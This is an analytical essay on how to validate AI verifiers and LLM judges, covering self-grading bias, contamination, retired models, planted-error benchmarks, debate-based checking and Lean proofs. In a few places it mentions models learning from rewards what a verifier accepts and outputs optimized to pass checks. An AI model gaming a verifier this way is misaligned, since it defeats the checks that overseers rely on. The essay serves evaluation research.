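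Annotator 1 may have been more lenient than Annotator 2, or may have had harder claims. The results can't show which, because the two samples contain different claims. The researchers could resolve this by having both annotators label the same claims and reporting each judge's agreement with each annotator. Both annotators labeled the same 49 claims in a preliminary round and agreed on 43, so this comparison is already possible on a small scale.

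### Independent model families

The video audit also used Gemini 3 Flash, a relative of the audited system, to choose which claims people would check. Half the claims in each sample were ones it had accepted, and half were ones it had rejected. If Gemini 3 Flash shares a blind spot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting errors are among the accepted claims. Annotator 2 found no unsupported claims among the 50 or so accepted ones, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% among accepted claims. That is higher than the audit's lowest estimate for all claims. A larger random sample of accepted claims would be a better test for shared blind spots.

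A judge that grades its own outputs might favor them, but neither study in which a judge did this shows that it did. In Zhang and Coston's study, Opus 4.8 judged its own responses and those of ten other models. When the prompts gave no hints, it identified 20 misleading claims in the first six models' responses, and 16 of those were its own. This is evidence against simple favoritism, although it doesn't show how many misleading claims Opus 4.8 missed. To measure favoritism, a developer has to compare the judge's error rates on its own outputs and on other models' outputs, using human labels for both.

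Reynolds tried using unrelated judges as a remedy. Mistral-small found six of the seven policy violations when it could see the expected behavior, compared with three for the self-grading judge. The two models also differ in size and ability, so independence may not explain the gap. No judge identified more than two of the 11 partial successes. Mistral-small had the highest agreement on task success, 77.8%, even though it never used the "partial" label in that run.

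Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as the panels in the previous section did. In *Not Self-Decidable*, a study from the company Confidential Core AI, Rhodes (2026) found that whether they do can depend on the material. Rhodes asked four models from three developers which conditions in a rule ordinary code could check. Code can check that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, for example, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". On regulatory text, the models erred in different directions, and they were wrong about only one of the 33 conditions that all four considered checkable. On a credit agent's operating rules, they erred in the same direction, and they were wrong about seven of the 41 conditions that all four considered checkable.

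Rhodes also tried to validate automatically written checks by comparing them with another model's verdicts. For some conditions, those verdicts never varied. Of the other conditions, 62.2% were truly checkable. Among the 27 of these that passed the comparison, the share was hardly higher, at 66.7%. Rhodes attributes this to blind spots that the models share. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and an LLM had also assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text.

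The remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as results from running code or testing on items with known answers. Rhodes's replacement test changes the data that a check reads and confirms that the result changes when it should. It also rejects any check that relies on information the agent itself can write. The test caught five of the seven mistakes on the credit agent's rules, but it approved automatic checks for only 27% of the conditions, compared with 56% for a unanimous vote.

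Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a prominent measure that relies on the company's own models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. The figure may still be right, but the rated model, the raters and the publisher all belong to the same company. Outside experts could check it by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the original ratings. The sample should cover both dates, because a change in how the raters apply the scale could look like a change in Claude's role.

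### Independent test data

A verifier may do well on public test items because it saw them, or discussions of them, during training. Zhang and Coston evaluated models on healthcare and employment data from published studies, so they renamed the columns, altered the numbers slightly and removed some details. The newer models still named a source or related study in 26.3% of their healthcare responses, compared with 1.6% of their employment responses.

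Some of those responses may only have cited relevant research, and a model can recognize data without mentioning it. The newer models avoided the trap without a hint in 78% of employment responses but only 2% of healthcare responses. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from the extensive literature on the employment data, although the models rarely named it. Searching for source names is therefore a weak test of whether a model knows the data. It is better to write new items and keep them private, or to collect outputs after the verifier's training ended.

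The items also need to resemble current work. InvisibleBench's 60 conversations came from an earlier generation of models than those on its leaderboard, and according to the manifest, they don't directly test its verifiers on newer models' phrasing. Even when the items are current, error rates measured on ordinary outputs may not hold for outputs that a model has optimized to be accepted.

### When the verifier no longer exists

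An outsider can't rerun Rhodes's panel. The provider retired the Claude Sonnet version after the study, and Rhodes had called GPT-4o through an alias, a name that its provider can reassign to a newer version. Rhodes therefore released the label files so that others can recalculate the published statistics, but nobody can test the same panel on new items.

When Rhodes repeated the labeling months later, Llama-3.1 gave the same answer 99.4% of the time, Claude Opus 99.0% and GPT-4o 97.2%. The upgraded model's labels did not reproduce. Even the 2.8% of GPT-4o's answers that changed would be enough to determine whether a verifier meets a 2% limit on false accepts.

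Developers should call a dated version of the model and save every verdict. Before the provider retires that version, they should run it and its replacement on the same labeled items, then validate the replacement as a new verifier. Developers can also use a model with downloadable weights, since a provider can't withdraw copies that others already hold. Reynolds ran such models locally and recorded the software version and settings, so the pilot is easier to repeat than many larger studies. But the small models in the pilot were poor judges, and running a large model locally is expensive.

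### What an outsider needs, and why developers withhold it

An outside validator needs five things, and a developer can have a legitimate reason to withhold each of them.

| Needed | What it lets an outsider do | Reason to withhold it | Partial substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Rerun the verifier | It may reveal an unreleased model or the design of a commercial product | Supervised access to the running verifier |
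| Prompt and rubric | Look for leaked answers and unfair criteria | Others could tailor outputs to them | Confidential inspection |
| Raw verdicts | Recalculate error rates, including for each model or group | The outputs may contain private or dangerous material | Verdicts and labels without the outputs |
| Label records | See how often people disagreed and who settled it | They may expose individual labelers | Votes under pseudonyms |
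| Private test items | Check their quality and test other verifiers on them | They lose their value if they leak | Inspection of a sample that the developer then retires |

InvisibleBench keeps its verifier prompts private to prevent gaming, but publishes a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. Readers can see whether two runs report the same prompt, but they can't tell whether the prompt is good. The hash also covers only the prompt, so it would stay the same if the underlying model changed. In April 2026, the developer revised all 49 verifier prompts, which changed every hash. The manifest requires new validation results after such a change, but it doesn't date the results for the two verifiers with perfect scores, so readers can't tell whether those results apply to the revised prompts.

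Keeping a verifier's prompt secret makes it harder to write outputs that exploit its rubric. Secrecy gives less protection in training, where a model can learn from its rewards what the verifier accepts without seeing the prompt. It also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the prompt, and the April revision shows that such mistakes occur. In 65 of 72 contested decisions on one check, the old prompt had made the verifier fail the chatbot too readily.

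Withholding label records also limits what outsiders can check. Reynolds plans not to release the outside evaluators' individual votes, because the study is about the items and not the people. This protects the evaluators, but it prevents readers from calculating how often the evaluators disagreed. Publishing agreement figures for each item would protect them almost as well. InvisibleBench reports a kappa of 0.747 for one check, excluding ambiguous conversations. An outsider with the labels and verdicts could calculate kappa with those conversations included.

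Much of this conflict disappears if the outsider can use the verifier without reading its prompt. The test could work as follows:

1. The developer fixes the verifier and publishes the model version and a hash of the prompt.
2. The outsider collects new outputs, has at least two people label them, and publishes a hash of the labels.
3. The outsider runs the verifier on these outputs through the developer's system and keeps every verdict.
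4. The outsider reveals the labels and publishes both error rates.

The hashes stop either side from secretly changing its material afterwards. They don't prove that the verdicts came from the registered verifier, so an inspector has to watch the run or examine the system. The developer can also record the outputs during the test, so the next test needs new ones. For a 2% limit on false accepts, each new test needs at least 149 new incorrect outputs.

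University researchers, commercial evaluators and competitors could all validate a verifier. A competitor has the skill and computing power but also a stake in the result, as in the disputed benchmark audits described earlier. A commercial evaluator may want the developer to hire it again. University researchers may have less of a financial stake, but they often lack access and money. In a sensible arrangement, the developer pays a fixed fee in advance, the outsider chooses the items and labelers, and both agree beforehand that the outsider will publish the result whatever it is.

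### What official guidance requires

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the most direct official advice on graders in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party evaluators. The document recommends validating automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, checking the grader for bias and calibration, and using the same graders and rubrics for every model in a comparison. It describes automated evaluation as most useful alongside periodic human review.

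This advice sets no minimum accuracy for a grader and doesn't specify who should supply the human judgments. A developer could follow it with a single employee's labels and report raw agreement, which Norman and colleagues describe as the usual practice. The judge that missed every inaccurate explanation would score 97% on raw agreement. The document also leaves evaluations of AI agents largely to other guidance, although some of the hardest verifiers to validate are those that judge agents.

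The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted practices for automated benchmarks, called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and presents it as a step toward voluntary adoption. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also calls the practices voluntary. Voluntary practices can't by themselves oblige a developer to reach any level of accuracy. NIST (2026) also took comments on a draft evaluation framework called TEVV-Athlon until October 6, so the framework's text may still change.

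According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A grader with unknown error rates would make internal validity hard to demonstrate, and a retired model could undermine reproducibility. But these are general standards for evaluations and don't imply a particular false-accept rate.

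Under audit rules such as California's auditor registry (AB 1405) and Illinois's SB 315, an auditor's credentials don't establish the accuracy of the grader the auditor uses. A rule that covered graders properly would have to set a limit for each kind of error and specify which outputs the limit applies to, how many labeled items the test needs, and who may label them. Until a rule does this, anyone who commissions an audit can put these terms in the contract.

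## Validating a verifier on work its human checkers cannot reliably judge

An independent validator still needs people who can tell whether an output is correct, but on the hardest work those people may be wrong as often as the verifier. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, says that evaluation builders first hired undergraduates, then PhD students, then field experts, and found that even the experts are sometimes slightly wrong.

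In a more extreme case from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), one clinician judged 222 long answers to difficult medical questions, of which 62 were correct and 160 flawed. The clinician's F1 score was 0.548, compared with 0.437 for marking every answer "correct" and 0.937 for the best model. Several clinicians produced the reference labels, so a panel would probably have done better than this clinician, but agreement with this clinician would be nearly useless as a measure of the model's performance.

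If experts judge a share e of accept-or-reject items correctly, a verifier judges a share v correctly, and their errors are independent, the two agree on a share e × v + (1 − e) × (1 − v) of the items.

| Experts' accuracy | Agreement with an 80% accurate verifier | With a 90% accurate verifier | With a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 60% | 56% | 58% | 60% |
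| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With experts who are right 95% of the time, about 55 items per verifier give an 80% chance of telling a perfect verifier from one that is 80% accurate. With experts who are right 60% of the time, it takes about 2,400 items per verifier. The 60% figure is realistic, since the PhD students who labeled claims for *DeepFact* were right on 60.8% of those with known answers. Telling the two verifiers apart is even harder if the less accurate one shares the experts' mistakes.

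A validator can avoid relying on such experts by planting errors, having models argue over claims small enough for a weaker judge to check, or using formal proof.

### Planted errors in policy papers

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark to find out which AI verifiers they could trust to check 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of a policy. AI had written the papers for the two economists' project at the University of Zurich between January and April 2026, and reviewing them all by hand would have cost too much.

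The economists started with a taxonomy called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists critical errors that a policy evaluation can contain. As an example of what a verifier should check, they imagine a paper that claims to have downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, run a particular kind of regression and found a statistically significant effect of 15 percentage points. Each of these claims is either true or false, whatever a reviewer thinks of the paper. The published results use version 0.92 of the taxonomy, and the economists expect to keep revising it. They don't claim that it covers every error, so a verifier could get a perfect score on the benchmark and still miss a kind of error that isn't in the taxonomy.

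The main measure is recall, the share of known errors that the verifier detects. If one error is enough to reject a paper, recall on papers with a single error equals specificity.

| Models | Recall |
|---|---|
| First reasoning models, about 18 months before the study | About 30% |
| Best models by February 2026 | About 83% |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 99% |

The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year, and combinations of mostly open-weight models were among the most cost-effective verifiers.

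The 99% applies only to the pool of papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall drops when a paper contains several. A verifier that stopped after the first error it found could score 100% on single-error papers but only 50% on papers with two. The drop matters less when one error is enough to reject a paper, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to repair the paper. If errors are detected independently, a verifier with 99% recall per error would find all the errors in a ten-error paper about 90% of the time, and one with 80% recall would do so about 11% of the time. The main sample covers 80 verifier configurations, but the panel that tests how errors interfere covers only 18 and leaves out some of the newest models.

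The 99% also has no matching precision figure. For precision, an expert adjudicated findings from an older model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when the economists chose it. Using an expert here is reasonable because judging a specific finding is easier than searching a whole paper for errors. But the newer model may have a different rate of false alarms, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that a critic can reach any recall by blocking more. Suppose a verifier checks 300 flawed and 700 sound papers and catches 99% of the flawed ones. If it also rejects 5% of the sound papers, 89% of its rejections are right, but if it rejects 60% of them, only 41% are.

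Measuring false alarms requires items without errors, which are hard to make. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the AI auditor flagged real defects in items that the researchers had built as clean, including a report of a run that no file had performed. Counting those flags as false alarms would have penalized the auditor for correct findings. Error-free items are easier to make when the answers are short. *Where the Verifier Fails* rewrites a correct answer in a mathematically equivalent form, so any rejection of the new form is provably wrong and needs no human adjudication.

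*To Err Is Human* (2025) measures precision and recall on different material. To measure precision, researchers checked all 316 alleged mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. To measure recall, they planted six mistakes in each of 15 copies of papers, 90 in total, and ran the checker three times on every copy. The recall figure excludes mistakes that were already in the papers, and the precision figure holds only for papers with a similar share of real mistakes.

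### Finding an error and identifying it

A verifier can reject a flawed output for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested both whether models could tell correct solutions from flawed ones and whether they could identify the error. Their collection, FindTheFlaws, has five groups of material covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law, and Lojban, a constructed language. The table gives the best model's result on three of the sets.

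| Set | Source of the flaws | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Identifying the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Models' own mistakes on difficult medical questions | 0.937 | 80.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Experts wrote flawed solutions to science questions | 0.799 | 69.1% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Models wrote flawed solutions to theorem-based questions | 0.872 | 87.4% |

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look because half the solutions in each of the last two sets are correct, so marking everything "correct" would score 0.667. The 69.1% shouldn't be compared with 100% either, because even when the model o3 received both the correct and the flawed solution, its description of the first error matched the experts' only 78.5% of the time.

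The hardest task used arguments about computer programs that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40.1% of them and human experts in 26.4%. A verifier that checks only the conclusion would accept all of these arguments, so a planted-error test should give credit only when the verifier identifies the planted error. Scoring the test this way requires judging whether the verifier's description refers to that error. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to make this judgment and acknowledge that the model may favor certain styles of explanation.

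The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current verifiers perform. The material is still useful for experiments in which a weak model has to check a stronger one.

### Why the recall may not carry over

The people who plant errors in a test also decide how hard those errors are to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports tests with 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, at several levels of severity. Detection rates generally rose with severity. The best systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while two open-weight models built for reviewing caught less than 5% of even the blatant ones. The same verifier would therefore have higher recall on a benchmark with more blatant errors.

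Unlike planted errors, real errors have also survived the author's own checks. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) describes a randomized experiment in which applicants for research jobs were more likely to notice a coding error when it produced an unexpected result. The errors that remain in finished work will therefore tend to be the ones with plausible results. The paper also cites a finding that a quarter of recent studies in 12 leading economics and political science journals had some coding error.

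An example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose a verifier finds 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. On 100 planted errors, 50 of each kind, its recall is 60%. If authors had first removed 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, 10 easy and 40 hard errors would remain, and the verifier would find 21 of those 50, or 42%.

The mix of error types causes a similar problem. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which is based on 100 errors planted in 10 psychology papers, suggests using the verifier's recall on each type of error to estimate the natural mix. Suppose a verifier finds 80% of planted calculation errors and 10% of planted design errors. In real papers it flags 8 calculation errors and 3 design errors, and people confirm all of them. Dividing by recall gives an estimated 10 calculation errors and 30 design errors, so the verifier found 11 of 40,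 or 27.5%, compared with 45% if the two recall figures are simply averaged. This is a sensible correction for the mix, but it assumes that the verifier finds natural errors of each type as often as planted ones, and nobody knows whether it does.

How errors are planted may matter too. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built 713 paper-error pairs by automatically inserting errors that invalidate a key claim. Automation makes a large benchmark practical, but a language model may write errors that are unusually easy for other language models to spot. In FindTheFlaws, the best model did better on the medical answers, where the mistakes arose naturally, than on the science solutions, where experts wrote the errors. The subjects and questions also differed, so the results don't show whether the source of the errors mattered.

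Real errors that someone has already found avoid the artificiality. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* introduces a benchmark of proofs from mathematics papers whose authors later corrected them. This test is more realistic, but it leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, and a model may have seen the corrections in training. I'd use both kinds of test and give more weight to the corrected papers where the two disagree.

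### Letting models argue over specific claims

Checking a 50-page proof may be beyond a judge who can still check whether one step follows from the one before. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, built a procedure on this difference and called it critique-resilient benchmarking. Whoever claims that an answer is wrong must supply a witness, which is evidence that a judge can check from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The procedure works as follows:

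1. One model writes a question and answers it. Another model can attack the question or the answer, and if the attack succeeds, the question is dropped.
2. The other model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or makes a specific claim of error, with a witness.
4. The two models debate the claim for up to five turns each.
5. The remaining models vote on it. A unanimous vote stands, and otherwise a person decides that claim alone.

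An answer counts as correct if no valid claim of error succeeds against it. An answer that leaves out steps the judge needs can also lose, which discourages models from winning by being obscure. Marro and colleagues then estimate each model's strength β and each question's difficulty θ from the results, using the formula

chance that the answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − β)).

The chance is 50% when strength equals difficulty and 88% when strength is 2 higher. Nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard in advance.

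The team tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. After invalid questions dropped out, 1,897 results remained. The questioner accepted the answer in 1,201 of them and challenged it in 618, and in the other 78 the second model gave no answer. The panel of models unanimously upheld 566 challenges and rejected 10, and 44 went to people. (These add up to two more than 618, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

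The scores are stable enough to predict results on new questions. Predictions based on four fifths of the questions were right for 92.2% of the results on the remaining fifth, compared with 64.6% for always predicting the more common result. The ranking also correlated with scores from three mathematics competitions, with coefficients of 0.82 to 0.85.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the eight models were strong, scoring 82% or more on every competition, and four were weak, scoring 28% or less. A ranking that put the strong models above the weak ones and ordered each group at random would have a correlation of 0.76 on average. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can tell GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5, but gives much less evidence of how well it orders the best models.

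Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 to 1, so at most two neighboring models changed places in each. They conclude that weak models can adjudicate reliably. But people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results (2.3%), so replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking, however the models ruled.

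The direct comparison is more informative. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human adjudicators on 57 of 61 claims (93%, with a 95% interval of about 84% to 98%), although it was by far the worst at answering the questions. This suggests that judging a narrow claim is much easier than solving the problem. But some of the 61 claims may have been easy, because the panel sent a claim to people even when its members agreed that it succeeded and differed only on whether all of it was right.

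More seriously, nobody checked the 1,201 answers that the questioners accepted. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for economic theory, warns that a verifier that fails to break a claim hasn't certified it, and that an error shared by the proposer and the verifier would go undetected. Surviving criticism is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when fewer answers were right to begin with. If critics find 80% of wrong answers and never reject a right one, 92% of the surviving answers are correct when 70% were right initially, but only 68% when 30% were.

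A developer can apply the same idea to a verifier by requiring a witness for every rejection. Adjudicators who couldn't judge the whole output can then check what share of the rejections are justified, but this doesn't measure false accepts. The method also works only for errors that leave a checkable trace. If a program has a bug, the trace can be an input that makes it fail, but a policy recommendation that rests on poor judgment may leave none.

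### What a formal proof settles

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes Lean, a proof assistant in which the author writes a mathematical proof as code and software checks that each step follows the rules of logic. If the proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the checker is, so readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it. For a verifier of mathematical arguments, such proofs could supply reference labels that don't depend on an expert's opinion of the reasoning.

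The proof shows only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to check whether that statement is the claim the mathematician meant. A definition may differ from the usual one, or the conditions may be impossible to satisfy, in which case the statement is true but applies to nothing.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares two OpenAI announcements to show what can go wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and the result quickly gained acceptance. In August, OpenAI released ten more results, each with a complete Lean proof that used only three standard axioms.

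Four weeks later, one of the ten, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was still in dispute. The conjecture is roughly that an algebra built from a certain kind of infinite group determines the group. According to a critique, the groups in the counterexample don't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in it. It also appeared to be machine-written and to come from an institution that existed only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right.

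The amount of reading wasn't the obstacle. Kallel and El Louadi measured the release:

| Part of the release | Size |
|---|---|
| Proofs, which software can check | 20.6 MB |
| Statements, which someone has to read | 55.6 KB |
| Ratio of proofs to statements | 379 to 1 |
| Definitions written for the statements | 218 |
| Length of the disputed statement | 223 lines |

A reader can get through 223 lines in an afternoon, but judging them is harder because the statements define many standard concepts from scratch instead of using the versions in Lean's shared library, which many people have already checked. The disputed statement has 22 such definitions, and judging them requires someone who knows both this branch of algebra and Lean. OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this doesn't prove that no person read the statements, but no qualified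 specialist appears to have published a review of the disputed one.

Small differences in a statement can change its meaning. An earlier formal project on the densest way to pack spheres used an error bound whose constant could differ for each packing, but the intended claim needed one constant for all packings. The project was careful, and the mismatch was not an error the proof checker could detect. In the disputed OpenAI statement, one definition covers only mathematical objects of a restricted size class, and an expert has to judge whether that restriction is harmless.

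Their account of the dispute has a weakness. They report that the formal statement includes the allegedly violated condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, and if the checker is sound, the groups in the formal proof meet that condition and this objection in the critique fails. The open question would then be whether the other definitions are right. A valid proof still didn't end the argument, but the argument may have lasted partly because people were disputing something the checker had already settled.

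Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine could check what a statement means. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a machine needs a formal version of the question, and then someone has to decide whether that version is faithful. This shows that a proof can't establish its own meaning, but not that people have to do all the reading. Where the shared library has a definition, Lean can check a proof that the new definition is equivalent to it, which would leave fewer of the 218 for experts. An AI agent could read the rest, with no guarantee of being right but with an error rate that a validator can measure.

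They propose labeling each result with one of four levels of assurance:

1. Software has checked the proof.
2. The statements are also in separate files for independent review.
3. A named expert has reviewed the statement.
4. Someone has also argued in print that the statement matches the original question.

They place the August release at the second level and consider the May result to have in effect reached the fourth. Two cases from one company can't show that human review caused the difference in how mathematicians received the results. Publishing the level would still let readers know whether anyone qualified had looked at the statement.

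### What each method can certify

| Method | What a good result establishes | What people still have to judge | What can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The verifier finds a measured share of known errors | Whether natural errors are as easy to find | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Argument over specific claims | A particular objection is right | Whether the witness supports the objection | Errors that no critic raises |
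| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement means what its author claims | A wrong definition or an empty statement |

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, but only for claims someone can state formally, which excludes most of what verifiers judge. Argument over claims covers more subjects and works best for confirming rejections. Only planted errors give a direct estimate of the false-accept rate, and that estimate holds only for similar errors.

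Planting errors can also measure the weak point of each of the other methods. Planting known errors in answers shows how often critics miss them, and that rate is needed to interpret a result where critics find no errors in an answer. Planting wrong definitions in formal statements shows how often the statements' reviewers miss them.
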